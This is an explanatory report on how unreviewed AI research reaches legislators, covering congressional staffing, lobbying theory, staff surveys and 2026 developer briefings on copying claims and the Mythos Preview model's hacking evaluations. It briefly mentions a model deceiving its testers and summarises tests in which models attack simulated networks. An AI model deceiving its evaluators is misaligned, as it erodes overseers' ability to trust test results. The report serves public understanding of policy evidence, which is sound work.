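# How unreviewed AI safety findings reach legislators: briefings, fellows, advocacy groups and newsletters

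## What is an unreviewed finding, and who works for a legislator?

Legislators who write rules for artificial intelligence depend on research that they rarely read. A result about AI risk, such as evidence that a model can carry out part of a cyberattack or that it deceived its testers, usually comes from an AI company, a university group or a small non-profit. It can reach a legislator within days, while independent experts may take months to examine it or may never do so. An unreviewed finding is a result or claim that someone uses before any independent expert has checked it. Such findings reach legislators through private briefings, experts temporarily placed in legislative offices, advocacy and industry groups, and newsletters. Most of the evidence on how this happens concerns the US Congress, with some from the UK Parliament and US state legislatures.

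### The forms a finding takes

For example, an AI model might attempt a hacking task 100 times and succeed 30 times. A legislator's aide can check more or less of this result depending on the form in which it arrives.

If the researchers publish in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, the aide can read what the task was, how the team scored it and how often the model failed. Two or more outside specialists will also have questioned the draft. Their review doesn't guarantee that the finding is correct. Referees judge whether the account of an experiment is coherent, but they seldom rerun it. They also disagree with each other. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached opposite decisions on about a quarter of them.

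A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before peer review. AI preprints usually appear on arXiv, a free online archive whose moderators check a paper's subject and form but not whether its results are right. Preprints also appear in policy documents. An aide, or any expert she calls, sees the same methods and numbers in a preprint as in a journal article. A preprint with its code and data attached may even be easier to test than a refereed paper without them, so ranking refereed papers above preprints is only a rough guide.

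Much of what the public learns about the newest models comes from company reports, especially system cards, which developers publish with their models to describe their abilities, tests and risks. The aide learns from a system card that the success rate was 30 per cent and perhaps what sort of task it was. The company often keeps the tasks and the records of the attempts private, sometimes for good security reasons, and outsiders may not have access to the version it tested. Some developers provide a partial check by letting outside organisations run tests before release, on terms the developer sets, and publishing a summary of the results.

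When the aide watches the model succeed at a live demonstration, she can verify that it succeeded once, with that prompt. She does not learn about the 70 failures, or how many prompts the presenter tried beforehand, unless she asks.

The last kind of unreviewed finding is a spoken claim in a closed-door briefing, a private session for legislators or staff with no public transcript (some are also classified). Listeners have no document to send to an expert and nothing to hold the speaker to later. Staffers interviewed for the Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress*, a Harvard study whose figures date from 2019, still valued these briefings because members feel free to ask questions off the record.

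### Who is on the receiving end

An aide usually hears the finding first. Each member of the US House of Representatives has a personal office, which the law caps at 18 permanent employees plus up to four in part-time or similar posts. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted the names in House telephone directories and found an average of about 15 people per office, about eight of them in Washington. Several of those eight manage the schedule, deal with the press or answer the mail. The few who handle legislation each work on two to six issue areas every day, according to the *Congressional Capacity Brief*, so the aide who covers AI may well cover farming and telecommunications too.

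Congressional staff do not stay long. The *Congressional Capacity Brief* puts the average tenure on Capitol Hill at 3.1 years, and 43 per cent of staff plan to leave by the end of the two-year Congress they are working in. LegBranch's *Congressional Brain Drain* reports that roughly a third of legislative staffers have not yet served through a full Congress. Figures on staff plans and workloads deserve some caution because they come largely from voluntary surveys. Of the 8,485 staff who were sent the Legislative Branch Capacity Working Group's *Congressional Capacity Survey* in 2017, 441 replied, or about 5 per cent.

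Pay is part of the explanation. The Congressional Research Service (2025), Congress's research arm, put median pay for a House legislative assistant in 2024 at $78,605, in 2025 dollars. An engineer who understands AI systems can earn far more elsewhere. One staffer told the Belfer Center, "You can't afford the people who know enough to know what you don't know." Those who do build up knowledge often leave to become lobbyists. LegiStorm, a firm that sells data on congressional staff, counted a record 866 members and staffers moving into lobbying in 2025 in its *Revolving Door in Congress*. The House also has fewer entry-level jobs. Using his own company's data, Awan found in *When Interns Become Infrastructure* that core entry-level posts fell from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025, while interns, most of whom leave within months, took over similar work.

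Committee staff specialize in their committee's subject, and they tend to know more and stay longer than staff in personal offices. Personal offices rely on them to judge technical information or recommend an expert to call. The House had 1,947 committee staff in 1994 and 1,258 a year later, after a new majority cut Congress's budget. By Petersen's count, it had 1,170 in 2023.

A British MP's office is even smaller, with public money for roughly four or five full-time posts. The staff spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and one researcher in Westminster may handle every policy subject the MP works on. Select committees, the cross-party groups that examine the work of government departments, have their own small teams.

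### In-house expertise, and the office that Congress closed

Both legislatures provide their members with some in-house research support. The Congressional Research Service, founded in 1914, answers members' questions in confidence and quickly summarizes existing work, although staffers told the Belfer Center that its analysts are mostly generalists whose science reports lack depth. An aide can learn from such a summary what a preprint claims, but checking whether the claim holds is a separate task. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has about 3,000 employees. In 2019 it set up a science and technology division with about 70 of them and planned to double that number. Staffers at the time estimated that it could handle two or three substantial technology projects a year.

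In the UK, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology serves both Houses. Its advisers interview researchers, officials and companies, and write short briefings called POSTnotes. Outside experts review the drafts before publication, so MPs get a checked account of the research, but the process delays it by some months.

Congress once had a larger analytical body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis?* (Patashnik and Peck, 2014) recounts that Congress built up its analytical bodies in the 1970s partly because presidents had captured the executive agencies whose analysis both branches used to trust. At its height, the OTA had about 200 staff. Two-thirds of them were researchers, and 58 per cent of the researchers held doctorates. The OTA also hired outside specialists on contract. It produced some 750 studies and set out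 where experts agreed, where they disagreed and what remained unknown. It listed policy options and their consequences without recommending any, and its experts were available at hearings to answer follow-up questions.

The Belfer Center credits the office with a very large saving on synthetic fuel made from coal. The Carter administration had proposed $86 billion for the fuel. In 1982 OTA reported that the technology was a less certain way to reduce oil imports than the alternatives, and Congress then cut more than $60 billion from the plan. Falling oil prices also weakened the case for synthetic fuel in those years, so the report was probably not the only reason for the cut.

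In 1995 the new majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Some members had long regarded it as partisan, it served fewer of them than Congress's other support agencies did, and abolishing a whole agency symbolized thrift. Congress lost its only body with the technical staff to analyze a contested claim and report on it to both parties. A House subcommittee proposed $6 million in 2019 to revive the office, but it stayed closed. A full OTA study took a year or more, so it would have been too slow to catch a company's claim about AI that an aide repeated a few days later. A nearby colleague with a doctorate in the subject might have helped in that time.

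The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) reports answers from senior staff in 2023 which suggest that access to good nonpartisan expertise inside Congress may have improved from the year before. But over the longer term, the support agencies' combined staff fell from 6,499 in 1979 to 3,833 in 2015.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

Outside groups supply information that legislators' offices lack. One former staffer estimated for the Belfer Center that about 90 per cent of the material an office receives is unsolicited. Another, who had also worked in government relations for a technology company, said that the newer an innovation is, the less public information exists about it and the more Congress turns to industry. Frontier AI is very new, so this would apply to it.

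Political scientists long had two main explanations for why groups give this help away, but Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, pointed out that both fit badly with what lobbyists do. On the exchange account, groups trade campaign contributions for votes, but the contributions are too small to buy votes. In one careful study, farm groups raised theirs by only $180 around the votes on the 1985 farm bill. Groups that make no contributions also regularly get access to legislators. On the persuasion account, groups use information that legislators lack to change their minds, but lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, rather than with those they would need to persuade.

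Their own explanation starts from a legislator's shortage of time. Influencing policy takes work, and she cares about several issues, some more than others, but never has enough staff hours for all of them. A lobbyist specialises in one issue and has time to work on it. On this theory, lobbying increases the effort she can put into the issues she cares about, without changing her preferences. Lobbyists help with policy analysis, political intelligence (who is wavering, what the other side plans) and plain labour such as drafting a speech or an amendment.

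Suppose an aide has ten hours a week for legislation and spends two of them on AI. An advocacy group saves her an hour by writing an AI speech she would have written anyway. If she keeps her priorities in proportion, she spends 12 minutes of that hour on AI and 48 on everything else, so the group has mostly freed her time for other subjects. If the group instead matches every hour she spends on AI with an hour of its own expert's time, each of her hours produces twice as much progress. Hall and Deardorff call this a matching grant and think it the more realistic picture, because a lobbyist can achieve little without the legislator's own effort and standing. Progress on AI rises by more than it would with a simple gift of time. Whether other subjects suffer depends on how willing the legislator is to trade one for another.

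The theory predicts that groups will brief their strongest allies first, especially those who can get most done, such as committee chairs and party leaders. They will not brief opponents, because that would subsidise the other side, and will seldom brief uncommitted legislators, who might waste the help. A research group with no money for campaigns will still get meetings with legislators who share its aims, and those legislators will often contact the group first. Persuasion makes sense when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is coming, and the result is in doubt, a combination that Hall and Deardorff think is uncommon. Later studies of lobbying contacts confirm that groups focus on allies, but also find that they approach legislators who lean only slightly to either side more often than the theory predicts.

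The theory may fit AI risk less well than farm policy. Many legislators have no settled position on AI risk, so a group that briefed only its existing allies would have few people to talk to. Some private briefings on AI look much more like attempts to win new allies than attempts to help existing ones.

The theory, which concerns lobbying in general, also holds that a lobbyist who shares a legislator's goal has no motive to mislead her. Even if that is true, an honest ally can pass on an unreviewed finding that later turns out to be wrong, and an office that welcomes the conclusion has little reason to use its limited time testing it. Furnas (2020), in *Outsourced Congress*, applies the argument to the aide, who decides which outside material the legislator sees and usually knows less about the subject than the people supplying it.

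This help also raises a question of fairness, because it comes from whoever can afford to provide it. Hall and Deardorff conclude that representation can be "compromised without individual representatives being compromised", because well-funded causes get more of a legislator's time even when nobody takes a bribe.

### The routes from researcher to legislator

A finding can take any of these routes, and often takes several at once:

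- A developer or researcher briefs legislators or their staff in private, sometimes with a demonstration.
- A researcher testifies at a public hearing or sends written evidence to a committee.
- A technology fellow, an expert who works in a legislative office for a fixed term and usually draws a salary from an outside body, explains the finding to colleagues.
- An advocacy group condenses the research into a briefing and takes it round the offices.
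- A company, an investor or a trade association sends lobbyists with its own research, or with criticism of somebody else's.
- A newsletter or news outlet summarises the finding, and an aide reads the summary.
- A committee aide passes it on to a personal office.
- An in-house research body covers it in a report.

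## What do legislative staff use research for, and whom do they trust?

Legislative aides can use research strategically, to support a position their office already holds, or substantively, to form or change a position. Suppose an aide receives a company report that a new AI model can find security holes in banking software. If her senator already sponsors a bill on testing such models, she may put the report into his next speech, which is strategic use. If he has no view on the bill yet, she may read the report to help him form one, which is substantive use.

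### How often research changes a position

*Science communication in Congress* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2023) studied how often each kind of use occurs in the US Congress. Between November 2017 and February 2019, the team interviewed 58 aides who handled energy, natural resources and science in members' personal offices. Sixteen interviews were long and exploratory, and the other 42 followed a fixed structure. The team also surveyed 68 scientists and engineers who had each spent a year in Congress, either on a fellowship managed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science or on the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's marine policy fellowship. Participants named the five issues they worked on most, and said whether their office already had a position on each and what they used scientific information for.

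Congressional staff used science strategically, to defend a position, 73 per cent of the time and substantively, to form one, 19 per cent of the time, according to *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary that the animal-advocacy research group Faunalytics drafted with a language model and edited by hand. For fellows the figures were 68 and 18 per cent. Azma (2024), in *Comparing Scientists’ and Non-Scientists’ Use of Science in Congress*, reports a 70 to 30 split for staff, so Akerlof seems to have used rounder numbers in a 2024 talk. The two versions probably differ because the first includes issues on which staff used no science. Its staff figures add up to 92 per cent, and a member of the research team wrote in Issues in Science and Technology's *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress* that science was relevant to more than 90 per cent of the issues staff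 worked on. Without the remaining 8 per cent, the split would be about 79 to 21. In all of these versions, staff used research to defend a position at least twice as often as to form one.

The pattern also seems to be old. Research on congressional committees in the 1980s found substantive use in roughly 17 per cent of cases.

Research can still shape the details of a bill in an office that uses it strategically. Nearly all staff used science for background and internal discussion, whether or not the office had made up its mind. Between 71 and 88 per cent used it to write or amend legislation. A senator who has already decided to regulate AI models might still change a threshold in her bill after an aide shows her a study.

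Akerlof and colleagues had expected the fellows to behave differently, because their scientific training and a full year to look into a subject should have given them more chances to inform an open decision. But the fellows used science in almost the same proportions as everyone else. In a post about the paper, Akerlof and colleagues attribute this to the structure and culture of Congress, which limit what one expert can change. The fellows' answers fit that explanation, since 58 per cent said that other considerations had outweighed the science. A fellow may understand a finding better than her colleagues do, but the office will mostly want it for the same purpose.

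The study's focus on energy and natural resources probably exaggerates strategic use, because these are among the most polarized subjects in Congress and few offices still have an open mind about drilling or climate policy. Aides who handle telecommunications or patents might make more substantive use of research. The study also left out the influence of particular committees. Relying on aides' descriptions of their own conduct may have understated strategic use, since some may have preferred to say that the evidence came before the decision.

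### What gets in the way

Aides found research harder to use when the office had no position yet. Faunalytics gives the share of staff who named each of the three most common barriers:

| Barrier | Office has a position | Office has no position yet |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough time | 67% | 94% |
| Sources that seem biased | 71% | 76% |
| Complexity of the science | 67% | 76% |

These percentages come from a few dozen people, so the small rise in complaints about bias could be due to chance. The rise in complaints about time is much larger. Staff without a settled position also had more trouble finding information, accessing it, knowing whom to ask, and understanding how researchers had presented it.

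Akerlof and colleagues attribute the difference to who does the work of getting research to legislative offices. On polarized subjects, advocacy groups bring studies to the offices that want them, much as Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory would predict. Fewer groups do this on quieter subjects, so aides have to search for studies themselves, even though research could make the most difference to decisions on those subjects.

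Close to 60 per cent of staff also had difficulty explaining science to people outside the office, a barrier that earlier studies had not identified. It matters because aides pass on most of what they learn, in speeches, press releases, hearings and meetings. An aide who only partly understands a result may misstate it.

Fellows reported fewer barriers of every kind. Only 28 per cent complained of biased sources and 30 per cent of inconclusive evidence. They already knew how to read a paper and whom to call about it when they arrived.

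### The sources that staff say they trust

Azma reports that staff and fellows both judged the credibility of a piece of science by the source's expertise and possible bias, and by the nature and quality of the publication. Results are less consistent across surveys in which staff rate their sources, partly because the questions differ.

The Public Affairs Council's *Surround Sound* (2019) describes an online poll of 87 congressional staffers and 86 federal employees in March 2019. The council is an association for people who work in lobbying and corporate public affairs. Across both groups, 90 per cent trusted the Government Accountability Office as a source of policy information, 88 per cent trusted the Congressional Research Service and 86 per cent trusted federal agencies. About 80 per cent trusted trade associations, 79 per cent trusted think tanks and 61 per cent trusted lobbyists.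 Among congressional staff, 79 per cent trusted large companies, compared with 59 per cent of federal employees.

The figure for companies counts anyone who reported "some" trust in them, which is a low bar. The margin of error is seven percentage points for the full sample and wider for the congressional half. Even so, the gap of nearly 20 points between trade associations and lobbyists is odd, because trade associations employ lobbyists to deliver their information. Respondents may have reacted to the word "lobbyist" more than to the people they meet.

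An older survey put academics near the top. David Rehr of George Washington University led a study of nearly 3,000 congressional staff and Washington lobbyists, which GW Today's *Credibility on Capitol Hill* (2012) summarized. Among the staff, 55 per cent named the Congressional Research Service as a valuable source, 39 per cent named academic or issue experts, and 32 per cent named the Congressional Budget Office. Rehr also asked what gains someone access to a member of Congress. Credible and reliable information was the most important factor for 45 per cent of staff, and an existing relationship was for 28 per cent. Only 2 per cent chose a lobbyist's powerful reputation or support from a political action committee. That last figure deserves less weight than the others, because staff seldom tell a pollster that money gains access to their boss.

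Senior aides gave a different account when a former colleague interviewed them at length. Kirshenbaum (2024), in *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making*, spoke to 26 current and former senior staffers between March and September 2022, 15 from Democratic offices and 11 from Republican ones. She asked where they would look for information on three subjects: the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS, genetically modified organisms, and climate change. From how often they mentioned each source and how warmly they spoke of it, she drew up this ranking:

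1. Party leadership
2. Committee staff
3. The internet
4. Constituents
5. Colleagues on the staff
6. Government resources such as the Congressional Research Service
7. Industry lobbyists
8. Academic scientists
9. Think tanks
10. Non-governmental organisations

Party came first for both Democrats and Republicans. Aides often used research strategically, searching for evidence to confirm what the party or the member already thought, and some felt pressure to defend talking points they knew were inaccurate. A Republican aide recalled of their office's decisions, "It wasn't really like, what does the research say?"

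Several aides thought academics understood little about how Congress works and expected data to settle questions that depend on much more than data. Some also said Republican offices distrust universities by default. Aides were wary of think tanks and non-profits because these groups raise money from the causes they promote. Industry lobbyists also depend on their clients' money, yet more than half of the aides considered them an important source. They valued lobbyists who had followed a subject for years and could immediately say what deal their side would accept.

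Aides with less than three years of experience were the most likely to use the Congressional Research Service, government agencies and the internet, while the longest-serving aides relied on colleagues, committee staff and industry lobbyists. Because many congressional staff leave within a few years, the typical aide who covers AI may rely on a search engine more than Kirshenbaum's ranking suggests.

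She recruited the participants through her own contacts, conducted every interview and did most of the analysis herself, and she acknowledges that this limits the study. But many participants said they would not have talked to anyone else, and senior aides are hard to reach by other means.

Academics placed second in Rehr's survey but eighth in Kirshenbaum's ranking, which may be partly because the parties moved further apart in the decade between them. The questions also differed. Rehr's category of "academic or issue experts" could include a specialist at a trade association, and aides can call a source valuable without using it. Kirshenbaum asked aides to describe where they would go for information.

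### The sources they use

Staff want more neutral expertise than they get. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81 per cent of senior congressional staffers called access to high-quality nonpartisan expertise very important, and 24 per cent were very satisfied with what they had.

Interest groups fill part of the gap. For *Who Has the Ear of Congress?* (2018), Hagedorn emailed a questionnaire to congressional policy staff in Washington in December 2013 and January 2014. She received answers from 446 of them, a response rate of 9 per cent, and from 83 former staffers she reached through colleagues. She asked how often they had relied on various sources for the issue that had taken most of their time in the past year. About 47 per cent relied on trade associations often or all the time, compared with 31 per cent for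 lobbyists and 29 per cent for constituents. One in five said they never relied on constituents.

Hagedorn's results show that many aides regularly rely on organisations with a stake in the outcome, including lobbyists, whom aides rate well below neutral sources when a pollster asks about trust. The results don't show that staff trust the Congressional Research Service but use trade associations instead, because the paper compares only the three groups above, although her questionnaire also listed Congress's support agencies and academics.

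Convenience explains much of this. A lobbyist answers the phone, knows the bill and can say how it will affect the member's district. One Republican aide told Kirshenbaum that she always called the lobbyists, partly because they could quickly send her information in a form she understood. Hagedorn, who spent seven years as a Senate policy adviser, views the arrangement favourably. She argues that trade associations employ people who know a subject thoroughly, and that many of the associations' members are also the legislator's constituents.

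For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in 2016. The survey covered 91 offices, according to Columbia University's magazine (Craig 2019). These senior aides estimated how their own constituents felt about policies such as raising the federal minimum wage and repealing the Affordable Care Act, and many of the estimates were badly wrong. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more distorted views of public opinion.

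That correlation doesn't prove that the groups caused the errors. An aide with business-friendly opinions might both seek out business groups and assume that voters agree with her. But Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also ran survey experiments and found that aides considered letters from businesses more representative of constituents' preferences than letters from ordinary constituents.

These results concern public opinion, but a one-sided set of contacts could mislead an aide at least as much about research. She has many ways to learn what her constituents think, including their daily phone calls and letters, but far fewer ways to check a laboratory result.

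### How far this applies to AI

Nobody collected this evidence with AI in mind. Kirshenbaum finished her interviews in September 2022, about two and a half months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the other surveys are older. How well the findings apply to later years depends largely on whether an office has already taken a side.

Research has more room to influence a legislator who has no settled view on AI risk than it has on climate policy. A member of Akerlof's team made this point about emerging technologies in general in Issues in Science and Technology in 2025, and added that such openings are unlikely to look like the charged disputes that dominate the news. An aide to such a legislator would also face the worst of the barriers to using research, with little time and few contacts, so a researcher with a clear explanation could have unusual influence.

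Akerlof and colleagues expected aides to search for evidence themselves on subjects that have not yet polarized, because few groups would bring it to them. AI may be an exception, since developers, research groups and trade associations already bring aides evidence unasked. This saves aides the search, but they still have to check what they receive, and they may never hear from researchers who lack the money or contacts to visit.

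The usual signs of credibility are less useful for AI research. An aide who checks the quality of the publication will often find only an unreviewed preprint or system card. She can instead consider the source's expertise and bias, but the people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that sells it. The trust surveys treat companies and academic experts as separate sources, but a scientist at an AI developer fits both categories.

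Staff may be somewhat sceptical of warnings of disaster. A Democratic aide told Kirshenbaum that people came to him all day with a crisis and that 95 per cent of the time they weren't telling the truth. He was presumably exaggerating, but a researcher with a real and alarming result will be competing for attention with everyone else who claims to have one.

The technical difficulty of AI will not necessarily make staff rely more on lobbyists. Hagedorn expected staff to turn to lobbyists and trade associations more when issues were complex, but found no significant effect. Her statistical models explained little of the variation between aides, so the question remains open.

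Once a senator has sponsored or opposed a frontier AI bill (one that puts duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models), her aides have a position to defend. If they behave like the energy and science staff of 2017 to 2019, they will mostly look for findings that support it.

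## What do AI developers tell lawmakers in private, and what do they ask for?

AI developers often use private meetings with legislators to describe what their newest models can do and to ask for particular policies. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held several such meetings with the House Homeland Security Committee, whose responsibilities include defending civilian government networks.

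### How a briefing works

Developers and lawmakers can each ask for a briefing. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese operation had used its model to carry out partly automated cyberattacks. Three Republican chairmen then wrote to Anthropic, Google and a security firm to request testimony, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) lists Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, among the witnesses at the public hearing in December. His team tests the company's models for dangerous abilities.

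Companies also start these conversations themselves. OpenAI began privately raising concerns about Chinese firms copying its models soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg article in the Taipei Times (2026). Outsiders often can't tell who started a conversation. A committee aide described one pair of briefings as "proactive engagement with these companies", which could mean that the committee invited the firms or that the firms offered to brief it.

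A company with a model to show sends a researcher along with someone who knows Congress. The audience may be members, aides or both.

A public hearing leaves a public record, while a closed-door briefing leaves the notes people took, any slides the company chose to hand over, and perhaps a few anonymous remarks to reporters. At a public hearing in June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its head of policy, told the House select committee on China that the US could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough without safety (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). Three months later he answered further questions from members in writing, including one about the military use of AI (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*).

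Lobbying disclosure forms show little of what developers tell lawmakers. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists files a report every quarter. The report gives the company's total lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000, the names of its lobbyists, the issues and bills they worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It doesn't have to name the legislator or aide, date the meeting or describe what anyone said. An employee who spends less than a fifth of her time on lobbying doesn't count as a lobbyist, so the form may omit a researcher who demonstrates a model to lawmakers. The Act also exempts committee testimony and written replies to an official's specific request. A reader might learn from such a form that Anthropic lobbied the House on cybersecurity in the spring of 2026, but not which of its findings the lobbyists used.

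### Three sessions with one committee

Clark, who had recently become Anthropic's head of public benefit, met committee members from both parties in March. Thomas (2026), writing for Newsmax, reports that they discussed how others can copy advanced AI systems and how sensitive technology crosses borders. A month earlier, Anthropic had publicly accused three Chinese firms of copying Claude and used the accusation to argue for tighter limits on sharing advanced technology. Press accounts don't establish whether Clark repeated that request to the committee members. Outsiders had no access to the customer records behind the accusation.

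Anthropic also needed political support in Washington that month because it was suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic said the label was a response to its refusal to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The administration said the dispute was about procurement and national security. According to Thomas, the dispute came up only briefly at the meeting.

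In late April, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the committee's staff a classified briefing on new models with strong hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic had withheld its model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in stages to different groups of users. The staff heard what such models could mean for critical infrastructure and discussed a White House memo accusing China of copying American AI on an industrial scale. That same week, government researchers showed House members AI models without their usual safeguards (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

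Neither company announced a policy request after the April briefings. But both were working with federal agencies, which are potential customers, to give them access to the models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the public announcement of Mythos Preview, had also argued that the model's hacking abilities gave the US and its allies another reason to "maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", with help from government. The briefings were classified, so outsiders could check only what the companies had said publicly about the same models.

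Members of the committee saw a live demonstration of Mythos Preview on 13 May. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* names Graham and Josh Tilstra, from Anthropic's national security policy team, as the presenters. An aide who attended said members watched the model find software vulnerabilities and reason through them. Press reports don't identify the software it examined or give the number of times the presenters had tried the task beforehand. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, couldn't attend, and neither could the cybersecurity subcommittee's chairman or its senior Democrat, whose office said staff would brief her afterwards.

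The aide concluded that federal agencies urgently needed access to the most advanced American models. Another attendee said that members of both parties focused on preserving the US lead in computing power. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reports that the members also discussed keeping advanced chips from China and asked whether the Pentagon's label was affecting talks about other agencies using Anthropic's models.

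All of this suited Anthropic, which sells access to its models and supports limits on chip exports, but lawmakers may not have gotten these ideas from the company. Many members of both parties already wanted to keep advanced chips from China, and a committee responsible for cybersecurity would naturally ask which agencies had the new tool. Without a transcript, an outsider can't separate what Anthropic requested from what the members already believed.

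### The claim that Chinese firms copied Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, has the clearest link between a disclosure and a request. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid rivals from doing it with Claude, which the company doesn't sell in China. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around the ban. By its count, DeepSeek had over 150,000 exchanges with Claude, Moonshot over 3.4 million and MiniMax over 13 million.

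Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical data attached to the requests, and that industry partners had confirmed some of the activity. It then connected the finding to export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic argued that the rapid progress at Chinese labs, which had seemed to show that the controls were failing, depended in significant part on copying American models, and that copying on such a scale required advanced chips. If so, chip limits would slow both copying and ordinary training.

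Slow progress in China would also have supported the case for the controls, by suggesting that they were working. Anthropic says it has always favoured export controls, and it would probably have asked for them whatever its investigators had found. The request may still be right, but a legislator should judge it mainly on other evidence about how well the controls work.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who helps build open AI models, tried to estimate how much the copying had helped. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, less than 1 per cent of the total, would make a negligible difference to its next model, and that Anthropic had listed DeepSeek first because Americans had heard of it.

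The other two firms had taken far more. Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and estimated that the two firms had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. His own team used 20 billion for one stage of training its Olmo 3 model. Data on the two firms' scale could meaningfully improve a model, but Lambert doubted that it was crucial to their success. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts.

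Lambert's position on chip limits is close to Anthropic's, though he does not accept all of its reasoning. He thinks Chinese labs query American models partly because they are short of computing power, in which case tighter chip limits would give them more reason to copy. He nevertheless expected limits on chip sales to achieve far more than attempts to stop copying.

Lambert had to take Anthropic's figures as given, because nobody outside the company could inspect the account records. Anthropic itself could see what the labs asked Claude but not what they did with the answers, so its statement about how much their progress depended on copying is an inference.

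The claim soon became part of a wider case against Chinese developers. OpenAI had sent the House select committee on China a memo about DeepSeek on 12 February and made it public, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that executives from both companies also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee about copying from China. In written testimony to the select committee in April, Mahmood (2026) cited the companies' accusations as evidence and said that all the major US AI companies had made them. Agreement between several companies provides some corroboration, but each relied on private records and competes with the firms it accused.

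In June Anthropic made a larger accusation, this time against the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Shortly before a hearing on AI, it sent a letter to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Anthropic wrote that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the exchanges focused on software engineering and on reasoning for multi-step tasks, the skills that earn Anthropic the most money.

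Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, urged Congress to respond with "export controls on advanced American compute". Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, about this. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Wolf said. An API is the connection through which customers' software uses Claude. Existing chip controls therefore wouldn't stop anyone from using a false account to copy Claude. Wolf pointed to a bill that would extend export controls to technology that foreign users access through cloud services.

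Osmonbekov also writes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a possible valuation of $1 trillion, and that investors might pay less if a rival could cheaply reproduce its product. Jay Ritter, an expert on such share sales, thought investors would care more about the threat to profits than about any prestige from being a target for copying. Rules against Chinese copying might protect national security, and they would also protect Anthropic's share price.

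### What an outside test of Mythos found

Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview were easier to test, because the company gave outsiders access to the model. Anthropic had announced that Mythos found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's evidence. In one experiment, Mythos wrote working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

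Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some of their claims are hard to verify. When they wrote, more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities still had no fix, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Experts had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them, but they were contractors working for Anthropic. For some of the undisclosed flaws, the company published a hash, a short code computed from a document. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company had the document when it published the hash, but this doesn't show whether the flaw is serious.

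The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and published the results in April 2026 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Its researchers built a simulated company network and asked the model to take it over. The full attack required 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

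The institute acknowledged that its test network had no defenders watching it and lacked some common security tools, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally trigger an alarm. The researchers concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but they couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed to complete another simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial control systems.

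A newer version of the model soon overcame these limits. On 13 May, the day of the House demonstration, the institute reported that it had finished the company-network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The simulations still left out many real-world defences.

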